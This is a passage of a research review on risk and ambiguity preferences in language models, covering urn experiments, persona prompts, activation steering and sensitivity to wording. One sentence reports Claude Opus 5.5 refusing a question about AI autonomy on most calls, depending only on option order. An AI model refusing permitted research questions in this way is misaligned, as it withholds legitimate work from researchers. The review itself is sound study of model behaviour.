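When thinking is on, an extra dollar of prize money is enough to tell the two explanations apart completely, whereas they are hard to tell apart at any prize when it is off. A reasoning model is therefore a much better subject for this test than a conversational one.

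Until someone runs such a test, the evidence is indirect, though some of it favors a tie-break. Two of the decks in Li and colleagues' Iowa task had the same long-run return. People chose them about equally often in the last ten rounds, but all five models favored one over the other. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the deck with rarer penalties, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 preferred the one with smaller, more frequent penalties. Language models often seem to have steady preferences between equally good options, with or without reasoning.

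Tak and colleagues may already have more direct evidence, because their test with losses included ten exact ties, such as an even chance of winning or losing $8. If Qwen3-4B refused nearly all of those bets with thinking on, it tends to choose the safe option in a tie even when the odds are given, and that tendency can explain the urn result without a separate attitude to ambiguity.

The aversion to ambiguity may be real, because models don't always choose the option with the highest expected value even after reasoning. Claude Opus 5 gave up a percentage point of expected return on the pension fund after doing the calculation correctly. A model that gives up expected return when the odds are stated could also do so when they aren't.

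A model may also fail to estimate the chance of red in the unknown urn. When Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-8B $100 today or $105 tomorrow, its chain of thought kept returning to the missing interest rate. The model calculated that 5 percent a day would make the options equal and judged that rate unrealistic, but still answered "Indifferent". Such a model might choose the known urn because it can't calculate an expected value for the unknown one. It might do so even when the unknown urn is offered at $31 or even $60. That would count as ambiguity aversion, but the cause would be an unfinished calculation. A researcher could check by asking the model for its best estimate of the chance of red before it chooses. If it answers 50 percent and still turns down the unknown urn at $31, the lack of an estimate isn't the reason.

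Qwen3-4B still seems more likely to be choosing the known urn only as a tie-break, because it pays little for safety when the odds are stated. The same reasoning suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol, which is close to risk neutral at low stakes, would stop choosing the known urn once that choice cost it a dollar. Claude Opus 5 is harder to predict, so testing it would be more informative.

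## Personas, roles and induced moods

A user can change a model's choices without retraining it by telling it to answer as a certain kind of person or in a certain mood. Most experiments with such prompts study risk rather than ambiguity. In the most relevant exception, researchers gave Ellsberg's urn problem to models prompted to answer in a sad mood.

### Sadness and the unknown urn

Tak and colleagues chose sadness because Baillon, Koellinger and Treffers had found in a 2016 experiment that it brought people closer to ambiguity neutrality. To see whether models would change in the same way, Tak and colleagues induced sadness by two methods.

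One was a persona prompt. It told the model to pretend to be a human with the emotion and to express certain feelings, and words such as "highly" set the intensity. The other was activation steering, which leaves the question alone and changes the model's internal state while it runs. At each token, every layer of a model holds a long list of numbers, h, that represents the text so far. The researchers compared these lists for emotional and neutral texts and found the direction, v, that best separates them. They then replaced h with

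h + β × v/|v|

Dividing v by its own length gives the added step a length of β, so β sets the strength. For Qwen3-4B, they added this step in two of the later layers, usually with β = 35.

The sadness prompt modestly raised Qwen3-4B's known-urn rate. Steering the model towards sadness lowered the rate, as sadness seems to do in people, and the drop was largest when the prizes were high. A larger β moved the choices further towards neutrality, but making the prompt's wording milder or stronger made little difference.

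The models' reasoning traces suggest why the methods might produce different results. Tak and colleagues' examples for money choices come from the larger Qwen3-8B and cover fear and anger, but not sadness. In one, the model chose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. When given a fear prompt, it wrote that the user wanted it to pretend to be afraid and that frightened people want security, and it took the $100. When steered towards fear, it wrote that it was shaking, lost track of whether it should name the better or the worse option, and eventually also took the $100. Tak and colleagues call the prompted response "thinking about emotion" and the steered response "emotional thinking".

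If Qwen3-4B treated the sadness prompt in the same way, it may have predicted what a sad person would do. People probably associate sadness with caution, which would make the model more likely to choose the known urn, even though the experiment on people found the opposite.

As with base models, a known-urn rate closer to 50 percent after steering may only mean that the model's choices depend less on the urns. If steering made a model with a rate of 98 percent answer at random in 40 percent of trials, its rate would fall to about 79 percent with no change in its attitude to ambiguity. Tak and colleagues found that steering made models somewhat less consistent, and that strong steering made their risky choices less sensitive to expected value. But random answers alone wouldn't explain why the effect grew with the prize. The control question with 60 winning balls against 50 would help to distinguish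 random answers from a change in attitude, as would steering the model by the same distance in a random direction.

Because the two urns paid the same prize, sadness may also have changed nothing more than how the model breaks ties.

### Fear and anger when the odds are known

In people, fear tends to reduce risk-taking and anger to increase it. Both methods moved Qwen3-4B in these directions when it chose between a sure amount and a gamble with stated odds. It almost never gambled when given a fear prompt, even one for only mild fear. With an anger prompt, it often took gambles worth less than the sure amount.

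Steering had more gradual effects, and the model still gambled more often as the gamble's expected value rose. Tak and colleagues summarized its attitude with an exponent, ρ, where the model values x dollars at x<sup>ρ</sup>. An exponent of 1 means every dollar counts equally. As they strengthened the fear steering, ρ fell from about 0.95 to about 0.8. If the model takes probabilities at face value, an even chance of $100 is worth as much to it as a certain $48 at the higher exponent and a certain $42 at the lower one.

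The test with sure amounts can't establish their claim that the fear prompt has an exaggerated effect, because a moderate dislike of risk is enough to produce the same result. The gambles were worth at most 15 percent more on average than the sure amount. For example, one choice at about that limit would be between $50 for certain and a 70 percent chance of $82, which is worth about $57 on average. Someone who values money by its square root would find this gamble only as good as a sure $40 and turn it down. That person would refuse every gamble in the test.

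The coin-toss test is better evidence of exaggeration. The fear prompt made the model refuse every bet, including an even chance of winning $14 or losing $5. Steering gradually raised the gain the model required for each dollar of possible loss, from about $1 to about $1.50.

Much of steering's effect seems to come through the chain of thought. When the researchers steered only the reasoning and not the final answer, the results on several of the risk tasks were broadly similar to those from steering both. In models without thinking, an induced emotion could shift the overall rate of gambling in the predicted direction, but the choices remained almost unrelated to expected value.

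Tak and colleagues used only sadness in the urn experiment, so there are no matching results for fear and anger under ambiguity. Fear is the more promising of the two to test, since a frightened person might well pay extra to know the odds.

### Rational, cautious and aggressive roles

A role can also describe how to make decisions. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, researchers told models to think of themselves as rational investors who follow expected utility theory. The models' answers became more rational and less human-like, but the researchers call the improvement economically modest. The role also affected how confident the models said they were and whether they described their reasoning as intuitive or analytical. Adding useful information to the role didn't reduce bias.

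Only one of the study's questions asked for a choice between urns, so the overall effect doesn't show how the role changed that choice, if at all. Even a model that followed the role perfectly could keep choosing the known urn, since expected utility theory allows either choice when two options have equal expected utility. The early test of GPT-4 is more direct evidence that instructions can change this choice. When the prompt included principles of rational choice, GPT-4 no longer showed the usual human pattern in Ellsberg's problem.

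Wang and colleagues tested roles that concern risk itself. They gave their six models the financial planners' survey with prompts in a neutral, cautious or aggressive tone, using five wordings for each tone. Scores can range from 13 (least tolerant of risk) to 47 (most tolerant).

| Model | Cautious | Neutral | Aggressive | Aggressive minus cautious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 21.4 | 27.8 | 31.2 | 9.8 |
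| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.7 | 25.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 17.9 | 26.9 | 38.2 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15.9 | 22.7 | 44.6 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.0 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 21.5 | 24.9 | 31.4 | 9.9 |

The roles shifted the tuned models most. The gap between the two roles is almost three times as large for Llama Instruct as for base Llama, and about 40 percent larger for the tuned Qwen than for its base model. This probably reflects how well each model follows instructions more than the strength of its attitude to risk. A base model that ignored the role on most questions would show a small gap whatever its attitude. The Llama trained on R1's output shifted about as little as base Llama, but its short answer limit may have cut off its reasoning before the role could have much effect.

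The tuned models also overshot. With the cautious prompt, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 14.7, so it must have given the safest answer to nearly every question. Wang and colleagues conclude that prompts control attitudes to risk qualitatively rather than quantitatively.

A model can score high on this survey while following the expected-value rule. One question offers $1,000 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $5,000, a 25 percent chance of $10,000 or a 5 percent chance of $100,000. The last option has the highest expected value, at $5,000, and also earns the highest risk score. On this question, an aggressive role moves a model towards the rule, and a cautious role has the opposite effect.

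Nobody appears to have assigned models these roles and then given them an Ellsberg test. The result is hard to predict from the survey because an instruction to be cautious doesn't specify whether to avoid variable payoffs or unknown odds.

### Demographic personas

A persona can describe a person without mentioning risk, which leaves the model to infer the person's attitude. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested this by giving two instruction-tuned models three tasks involving 400 invented people, half men and half women, spread evenly over ages 20 to 60. Each model first labeled each person as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. It then played the person and divided $10 between a fund of American shares and government bonds. Finally, still in character, it compared gambles with a list of sure amounts, and the researchers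 used these comparisons to estimate an exponent like ρ.

| Task | Llama 3 8B, men | Llama 3 8B, women | OLMo 2 7B, men | OLMo 2 7B, women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labeled risk-averse | 24.5% | 94.5% | 16% | 90% |
| Amount in shares | $6.33 | $5.11 | $7.13 | $6.50 |
| Exponent for gains | 1.218 | 1.219 | 1.005 | 1.005 |

Men and women differ enormously in the labels, modestly in the investments and not at all in the gambles. The pattern for age is similar. Llama labeled 54 percent of people in their twenties and 72 percent of those in their fifties as risk-averse, and its average investment in shares fell from $6.51 to $4.31. The exponents again barely differed. In a later version of the work, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) also report that models handle personas reasonably in simple tasks and worse in complex ones.

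This looks like a stereotype that the models express in response to questions that evoke it, but not when the task is arithmetic. The prompt for the gambles may have contributed to this difference, because it stated each gamble's expected value. OLMo's exponent was almost exactly 1, as it would be if the model simply compared the expected value with the sure amounts, whichever persona it was given. Llama's higher exponent means that it valued gambles above their expected value, for both male and female personas.

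The labels may not reflect gender alone either. Another language model wrote the descriptions, which are about 125 words long and include jobs and hobbies. One of the men is a 28-year-old engineer who follows the stock market and is interested in day trading. If the male characters have riskier hobbies on average, a model could label them differently without using their gender. Changing only the name and pronouns in each description would separate the effect of gender from that of the other details.

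The gambles had stated odds, and the investment task gave past average returns and their variability for both assets. None of the three tasks compared known odds with unknown ones, so the study can't show whether models predict that women or older people are more averse to ambiguity.

### Trained personalities and unfamiliar options

Developers can also train a personality into a model instead of describing it in a prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *More Than Just Style*, using DPO on about 12,000 pairs of replies. They made two versions of each of four models, based on a distinction from the Myers-Briggs personality questionnaire. They trained the "Thinking" version to prefer replies that stress logic and consistency, and the "Feeling" version to prefer ones that stress empathy and personal values.

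One task in the study comes close to testing attitudes to ambiguity. The model is shown one past payout from machine A and three from machine B, and chooses which to play. The odds of both machines are unstated, but there is less evidence about A. In another task, the model chooses between two lotteries with stated odds. The table gives percentages of choices.

| Model | Version | Picks the machine with fewer observations | Picks the lottery with more variable payoffs | Answers "B" to the lotteries |
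| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 74 | 54 | 58 |
| | Thinking | 84 | 51 | 38 |
| | Feeling | 31 | 70 | 91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 21 | 49 | 56 |
| | Thinking | 38 | 47 | 49 |
| | Feeling | 3 | 70 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Original | 49 | 71 | 74 |
| | Thinking | 58 | 68 | 67 |
| | Feeling | 40 | 75 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 34 | 75 | 86 |
| | Thinking | 37 | 76 | 83 |
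| | Feeling | 31 | 75 | 89 |

All four models chose the less familiar machine less often after training for Feeling and more often after training for Thinking. The two Llamas also chose the more variable lottery much more often after training for Feeling. At face value, training for Feeling made the Llamas more willing to take risks with known odds but less willing to accept ambiguity, where they had little evidence about the odds.

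The last column suggests another explanation, that training changed how readily the models answer "B" regardless of what B is. Every model answered "B" to the lotteries more often after training for Feeling and less often after training for Thinking. In the machine task, B is the machine with more observations, so this change would shift all eight trained versions in the direction that Liu, Wang and colleagues found. It could also explain part of the change in the lotteries, if the more variable lottery is usually B. Swapping the machines' names would show how much of the result depends on the label.

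The machine task is also complicated because the model has either one choice left or six. With six, trying the less familiar machine can be sensible even for a player who dislikes ambiguity, because the result helps with the remaining choices. Single-choice games measure attitudes to ambiguity more cleanly, since the player can't use what it learns, but the percentages in the table combine both kinds of game.

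The same researchers also gave the original models short prompts that asked for a Thinking or a Feeling approach. With the Thinking prompt, all four models chose the less familiar machine more often, by 4 to 29 percentage points. The Feeling prompt reduced that choice by 1 to 11 points. These are among the few results on how a persona prompt affects choices with unknown odds, although both machines' odds were unknown, so the models were not choosing between known and unknown odds.

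In the lotteries, the two prompts shifted each model's choices in the same direction, and in three of the four models their results were within five percentage points of each other. Llama 3.2 3B chose the more variable lottery in 54 percent of cases without a prompt and in 23 percent with either prompt. In Qwen2.5 7B, the share fell from 75 percent to 38 with the Feeling prompt and 43 with the Thinking prompt. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, where it fell from 48.5 percent to 41.5 with the Feeling prompt but to about 30 with the Thinking prompt. Because both prompts produced the change, a difference between logic and empathy can't explain it. The cause may be something the prompts share, such as the instruction to adopt a personality. Studies of personas therefore need a comparison with an irrelevant persona as well as with no persona.

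Liu, Wang and colleagues also gave trained models the opposite prompt, to see whether training or prompting had more influence. They report that the effect of training kept its direction in 74 percent of 138 comparisons, and conclude that prompts don't readily override trained tendencies. But their measure counts an effect as retained even if it has almost disappeared, or was zero to begin with. For the lotteries, the effect kept its direction in only three of eight comparisons. The Feeling version of Llama 3.2 3B chose the more variable lottery 70 percent of the time, but with the Thinking prompt this fell to 24 percent, almost the same as the original model with that prompt. More of the training effect remained in the machine task, where the same version chose the less familiar machine 66 percent of the time with the Thinking prompt, compared with 79 percent for the original model.

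### Changed preferences and acted stereotypes

A persona might change how a model weighs its options, or it might lead the model to give whatever answer seems typical of the character. In the second case, a model playing a cautious character may refuse a bet that is good enough for a cautious person to take.

One sign that a model's preferences have changed is that its choices still respond to what it stands to gain or lose. Steering towards fear preserved this response in the risk tests, at least at moderate strengths. Under the fear prompt, however, the model refused even very favorable bets on coin tosses. Another sign is that the change carries over to other tasks, but the effects of the demographic personas vanished when the models compared gambles with sure amounts.

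Cases where popular belief differs from actual behavior are also informative, because a model acting out a stereotype should follow the belief. The effect of sadness on urn choices may be such a case, and the sadness prompt did push Qwen3-4B away from the human result. This evidence is weak, though, because the model already chose the known urn so often that its rate had little room to rise.

Behavioral tests cannot rule out that a model is only playing a role very well. It could work out how much a frightened person would pay for safety and choose accordingly in every task. But someone who relies on the model's decisions would find it hard to tell such a consistent performance from a preference, and the difference might not matter to them.

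A test with urns could at least identify crude stereotypes. The urn described earlier holds 100 balls, with at least 30 red and at least 30 black, so the chance of drawing red is between 30 and 70 percent. The researcher offers the same prize on an urn with a known chance of winning and lowers that chance.

| Chance of winning with the known urn | Neutral chooser | Weight 0.75 on the worst case | Worst case only | Acts out caution |
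| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45% | Unknown urn | Known urn | Known urn | Known urn |
| 35% | Unknown urn | Unknown urn | Known urn | Known urn |
| 25% | Unknown urn | Unknown urn | Unknown urn | Known urn |

In the last row, the known urn is worse than the unknown one whatever the unknown urn contains, so no degree of ambiguity aversion can justify choosing the known urn. If a sad or cautious persona made a model more averse to ambiguity, the model would switch to the unknown urn at a lower known chance of winning, but never below 30 percent. A model that still picks the known urn at 25 percent with the persona, but picks the better urn without it, is probably acting out caution without weighing the odds.

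## Rewording, reordering and successive model generations

Listing two bets in the opposite order, or writing "5 in 10 times" instead of "50% chance", gives a model no reason to change its answer, unlike a prompt that tells it to be sad or cautious. If such reordering or rewording does change a model's choices, an experiment with a single version of the question can't establish the model's attitude to risk or to ambiguity. Most tests of this kind concern risk, but one study comes closer to ambiguity by replacing stated odds with words such as "likely".

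### One gamble in many wordings

Mikaelson and colleagues tested stability with their token gamble, a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount from 5 to 15. They offered each of the 11 sure amounts 50 times and used the model's choices to estimate its certainty equivalent, the sure amount worth as much to it as the gamble.

They then varied the question. The 37 structural versions changed its form, for instance by putting the options in a table or writing the instructions in the style of a lawyer or a game-show host. Nearly all of the 31 semantic versions added a sentence, such as a remark that it was Tuesday or that the tokens mattered a great deal. The researchers also reversed the order of the options, changed the answer format, and showed the sure amounts either together or one at a time.

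| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (same prompt repeated) | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.03 | under 0.01 |
| Sure amounts shown together or separately | 1.46 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Order of the options | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Semantic version | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | under 0.01 |
| Structural version | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | under 0.01 |
| Answer format | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0 |

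The first row gives a standard deviation in tokens, and the other rows give the largest difference in certainty equivalent between versions, so larger numbers mean less stability. Mikaelson and colleagues' figures show that Opus 5 is the less stable model, although their text describes it as the more stable one. Reversing the order of the options moved its certainty equivalent by almost a token, or nearly a tenth of the gamble's expected value, but had no effect on the other three models.

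The zeros for rewording slightly overstate the models' consistency. For the structural and semantic versions, the researchers left out the fifth of the results that varied most, so about seven structural versions and six semantic ones could have changed a model's choices without affecting the score. Some of the changes were also relevant to the choice. Two structural versions included an instruction to maximize tokens, which is close to an instruction to follow the expected-value rule. A sensible chooser might also be more careful after reading that the tokens matter a lot, so part of Opus 5's sensitivity to added sentences may be reasonable, though its sensitivity to order has no similar justification.

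A model can be stable without following expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues also reworded realistic stories in which models had often chosen cautiously. In stories where a bad result would close a bridge or lead to the seizure of a bank, rewording moved the certainty equivalent by only 1 to 6 percent of the range of payoffs. In stories where a bad result only meant less revenue or fewer trips, it moved by 15 to 24 percent. The researchers suggest that models answer steadily when the story points to one clear rule, such as maximizing expected value or never crossing a threshold. If so, a model could also be very steady in following a rule of preferring known odds.

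### What a certainty equivalent of 9.5 means

OpenAI's full-size models moved closer to risk neutrality in the token task with each generation. The estimated certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues describe the last figure as perfect risk neutrality, although the gamble is worth 10 tokens on average. The difference of about half a token comes from how a model chooses when the sure amount is exactly 10.

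| Choice when the sure amount is exactly 10 | Estimated certainty equivalent |
| --- | --- |
| Always takes the sure amount | 9.5 |
| Takes each option half the time | 10 |
| Always gambles | 10.5 |

All three choosers gamble when the sure amount is 9 or less and refuse the gamble when it is 11 or more. They all follow the expected-value rule, which allows either choice at a tie. The researchers fit a curve to the share of sure choices,

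chance of taking the sure amount = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(β₀ + β₁u)</sup>)

where u is the sure amount's position on the grid, from 0 at 5 tokens to 1 at 15. The curve crosses 50 percent at u = −β₀/β₁. If a model gambles against 9 tokens every time and takes 10 tokens every time, the crossing point lies midway between them, at 9.5.

The appendix supports this reading. In a related version of the task, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is 9.50, with a 95 percent interval from 9.02 to 9.98. The interval covers almost the whole gap between 9 and 10 because the researchers offered no amounts in between, so the data can't place the switch more exactly. The appendix also reports that in bare dollar gambles, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash switched to the gamble at the first sure amount below its expected value. The tie also explains GPT-4.1 mini's certainty equivalent of 10.02, which Mikaelson and colleagues call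 risk seeking. A model that chose by expected value and split ties evenly would score almost the same.

GPT-5.6's answers would also fit a slightly risk-averse model with a true certainty equivalent of 9.2. The dollar gambles limit how large such an aversion could be. For an even chance of $230 or $170, which has an expected value of $200, the estimates in the appendix imply that GPT-5.6 switches at about $198.70. The model may be slightly risk-averse or may just break ties in favor of certainty, but either way it gives up very little expected value for a sure amount here.

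This choice is also very stable, which matters for the urn experiments. GPT-5.6 took the sure 10 tokens whichever option came first and in most or all of the wordings. So a model can make the same choice under dozens of variations and still give up no more than a trivial amount for it, and the same may be true of a steady preference for the known urn. GPT-5.6's result concerns risk, so it doesn't show how that model would choose between urns, but it does show that a newer model can break ties consistently.

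Models that are nearly risk-neutral in small gambles become more cautious in large ones. Mikaelson and colleagues raised the gamble's expected value from $10 to $10 million and measured how far each model's certainty equivalent fell below it. This discount rose from nothing to about 8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, from about 5 to 15 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5, and from 10 to 24 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. People often become more cautious at higher stakes too, so the change may reflect an imitation of human caution, or a sensible policy, rather than instability. Either way, an urn test with a $30 prize may not predict what a model would do with a pension fund.

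The choices of Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, depended heavily on the version of the task. In the stakes test, which stated the gamble's expected value in the prompt, it stayed within 4 percent of risk neutrality at stakes up to $10 million. In the token task it also switched at 9.5. Yet in bare dollar gambles between zero and twice the expected value, it took the sure amount however small it was. Qwen3-8B is one of the models whose urn choices Tak and colleagues found erratic, and its choices under risk suggest the problem wasn't specific to ambiguity.

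### Order, framing and requests for an explanation

Ge and colleagues measured how stable the choices of 20 models are, again under risk. Their score for order is 1 minus the average change in how often a model picks a given bet when the bets swap places. If a model picks bet A 90 percent of the time when A comes first and 40 percent of the time when it comes second, its score on that question is 0.5. They scored consistency across three kinds of request for an explanation in the same way, using the largest difference between any two kinds.

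Order strongly influenced the conversational models but had almost no effect on the commercial reasoning models. The conversational models were also much more sensitive to a request for an explanation and to whether the payoffs were gains or losses. The open reasoning models were less uniform. Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo-3-32B-Think changed their choices significantly when asked for a mathematical explanation, but not when asked for a one-sentence explanation.

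The score for framing is harder to interpret. A model gets full marks if its preference between two bets reverses when gains become losses. Choosing by expected payoff produces this reversal, because a bet with a higher average gain has a higher average loss. But psychologists often find the same reversal in people who take a sure gain of 3,500 over an 80 percent chance of gaining 5,000, then risk an 80 percent chance of losing 5,000 to avoid a sure loss of 3,500. Someone who dislikes risk and takes the certain option both times scores zero, so a low score can come from consistent caution as well as from confusion.

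This may help to explain why Ge and colleagues found, to their surprise, that framing affected people less than it affected the conversational models. They also treated the 360 participants as a single chooser. A group that splits near 50:50 on every question scores close to 1 on all the consistency measures, as would a model that chose at random. High consistency is therefore informative only when the choices also clearly favour one option, as the reasoning models' choices did.

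In a small additional check, Ge and colleagues gave eight models prompts with three different opening phrases, such as "Here are" and "Please consider". The reasoning models' choices still had an average correlation of 0.91 with one another, but only 0.31 with those of the conversational models, so the division between the two groups doesn't depend on one opening phrase.

The order of the options can also determine whether a model answers at all. Mikaelson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 refused the question about an AI system's autonomy on 89 percent of calls when the gamble came first, and on 1 percent when the sure option came first. Opus 5 never refused. If refusals depended on order in an urn experiment, more of the answers would come from one order than the other, and a lean towards the first option would no longer average out.

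### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In a 2026 experiment of 25,920 calls, models often reversed their preference between two bets when asked for a price instead of a choice, though this change should not affect which bet they prefer. The experiment gave Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 pairs of bets with stated odds, one with a good chance of a modest prize and one with a smaller chance of a larger prize, such as an 80 percent chance of $10 and a 25 percent chance of $32, each worth $8 on average. In separate conversations, the models chose between the two bets and named a selling price for each. They frequently chose the safer bet but asked a higher price for the riskier one, a reversal that psychologists first reported in people in the 1970s.

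If c is the share of trials in which a model chooses the safer bet and v is the chance that it prices that bet higher, with ties counted as half, its inconsistency rate is

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

On the main version of the prompt, the average reversal rate was 48.4 percent at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7 percent at the highest. A model that chose and priced at random would have a reversal rate of 50 percent, but its reversals would be split equally between the two directions. At the lowest settings, models chose the safer bet and priced the riskier one higher in 38.9 percent of comparisons, and did the opposite in 9.5 percent. At the highest settings, the figures were 25.4 and 5.3 percent.

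Breaking ties in favor of the safer bet could account for part of this. Suppose a model prices both bets in the example at $8 and always chooses the 80 percent chance. It has followed the expected-value rule, but c is 1 and v is one half, so the formula gives an inconsistency rate of 50 percent. The experiment included pairs that were close to equal in value, and prices within 25 cents of each other counted as ties. Ties can't explain all of the inconsistency, because the models often priced the riskier bet higher.

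The same problem could arise under ambiguity. A model might choose the known urn but ask a higher price for a ticket on the unknown one, so its apparent attitude would depend on whether it was asked to choose or to set a price. This is another reason to measure matching probabilities, which come from choices alone.

### Words in place of stated odds

*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* extends the study of risk partway to ambiguity by testing chances of winning described only in words. For each expression, the table gives the numerical chance that each model treated as equally good, next to a typical human reading.

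| Expression | Human reading | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-5-Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost certain | 95% | 87.9% | 96.8% | 91.6% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.2% |
| Likely | 80% | 41.8% | 57.5% | 42.4% | 65.0% | 50.1% | 45.7% |
| Possible | 60% | 36.3% | 52.2% | 38.4% | 55.0% | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| Uncertain | 50% | 35.5% | 48.1% | 29.0% | 3.0% | 4.2% | 3.3% |
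| Unlikely | 25% | 33.5% | 38.3% | 19.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 2.5% |

The stated chances ran from 5 to 95 percent. A figure below 5 therefore means the model chose even the 5 percent chance more than half the time. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so when the alternative was a win described as "possible" or "uncertain".

For the smaller models, it is too generous to describe the ranking of the expressions as stable and broadly human, as the study does. Qwen2.5-7B, which the table leaves out, puts "likely" at 4.8 percent, below "highly unlikely" at 19.3 percent. Llama-3.1-8B puts nine expressions between 31 and 37 percent, although people's readings of them range from 10 to 70 percent. This narrow range resembles insensitivity to likelihood, which Baillon and colleagues measure with index a.

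One study makes it less plausible that the low figures for "likely" arise because the models take the word to mean a smaller chance than people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what probability, from 0 to 100, they attached to 11 expressions. The models' answers were mostly similar to people's or slightly higher. Their average for "possible" was about 51, compared with about 37 for people in the study's benchmark.

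We can compare the two studies by adding up the figures for "likely" and "unlikely". When Petridis and colleagues asked for numbers, the models' averages for these words added up to about 96. A model that was neutral to ambiguity and read the words in the same way should produce a similar total in its choices. Mistral-7B does, at 95.8. The other models in the table have much lower totals, from 75.3 for Llama-3.1-8B down to 48.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An ambiguity-averse model would show this kind of shortfall, because it would value both vague bets less.

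But there are other explanations for the shortfall. The two studies used mostly different models, and "unlikely" isn't the exact opposite of "likely". In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, the open models had to answer without reasoning, and the other two could reason but not calculate expected values. The prompt also lists the stated chance first and always labels it K, so a bias towards the first option or the letter K would lower every figure. A model offered a prize may also read "uncertain to win" as a polite warning that it will probably lose. The results are a reason to test these models for ambiguity aversion with urns, where the wording reveals less about the odds.

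The researchers then put the words into a standard set of lotteries, sometimes in only one of the two options. When only one option has the words, the choice is close to one between known and vague odds, and an ambiguity-averse model should choose that option less often. The researchers fitted an exponent to each model's choices, where a lower value means more caution about large prizes.

| Model | Stated odds in both options | Words in the safer option | Words in the riskier option |
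| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.585 | 0.573 | 0.463 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.534 | 0.571 | 0.384 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.503 | 0.409 | 0.563 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.598 | 0.564 | 0.647 |

Mistral-7B changes as an ambiguity-averse model would. It seems less cautious when the safer option contains the words and more cautious when the riskier option does. The two Qwen models change in the opposite direction in both cases, and Llama shows no clear pattern when the safer option contains the words. The effect of the words therefore differs between models. The models' treatment of losses and probabilities also changed.

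Some of these shifts could have occurred because the words didn't match the odds exactly. The researchers replaced Llama's 10 and 90 percent chances with "very unlikely" and "almost certain". In Llama's choices, those expressions were equivalent to 31 and 88 percent. Scaled to add up to 100, they become 26 and 74, which makes the lottery very different from the original. The researchers used scaled figures like these in the analysis, but a model that interpreted the words differently would still appear to have changed its attitude to risk.

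### More human or more neutral?

Studies seem to disagree about how models change from one generation to the next. *Behavioral Economics of AI*, which tested models from 2023 and 2024, found that newer and larger models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences. Claude 2 gave the usual human answer to one of six questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. The researchers conjecture that RLHF partly explains this, because it trains models on human judgements. On questions about beliefs, which have correct answers, newer and larger models were less human-like and more often correct. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of ten correctly and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten.

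Mikaelson and colleagues find that newer models are more risk neutral than older ones. Besides the GPT series, they compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, and in six of them the newer model chose the option with the higher expected value more often. The stories around the gambles also affected newer models less, shifting their choices in 43 of 141 usable cases, compared with 65 of 131 for older models.

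How the studies score ties explains some of the conflict. *Behavioral Economics of AI* includes a choice between $500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000, and then one between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Most people take the sure gain but gamble on the loss. The study counts this pattern as human-like and irrational because the two questions are worded so that the final sums are the same. But the options in each choice have the same expected value, as do those in the urn question if the model puts the unknown chance at one half. A model could therefore give the human answer to these questions and still be perfectly neutral in Mikaelson and colleagues' token task. A simple lean towards safety wouldn't produce the human pattern, though, because that pattern includes gambling on the loss.

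The dates explain more, because the newest models in *Behavioral Economics of AI* are from 2024, while the GPT series moved towards neutrality mainly after GPT-4.1. Models may have become more human-like until about then and more neutral afterwards. The later trend isn't uniform. The smallest GPT models became more cautious before they became neutral, with their certainty equivalent falling from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 for GPT-5.4 nano. Llama 4 Maverick and GLM-5.2 are more cautious than their predecessors in bare gambles, and Opus 5 is more cautious than most other leading models.

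Training for reasoning is a plausible cause of the later trend. Mikaelson and colleagues turned off the thinking modes in the GPT series, so longer thinking doesn't explain why the newer models were neutral. But the training behind those modes may still have changed how the models answer without them, as Ge and colleagues' comparison of ordinary and math-trained models would suggest. The comparison across generations can't isolate this effect, because size, data and preference training may have changed at the same time. If RLHF simply made models more human-like, though, its continued use should have worked against the later trend, and Ge and colleagues found no systematic effect of preference training under risk.

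Researchers could test this directly by giving the six preference questions to every generation of GPT, with thinking on and off. They could also add versions in which one option is slightly better, and report the results for the urn question separately.

### Rewording the urns

The experiment by Tak and colleagues comes closest to a rewording test among the urn experiments described earlier, but because its prizes are equal, it can't rule out a consistent tie-breaking rule.

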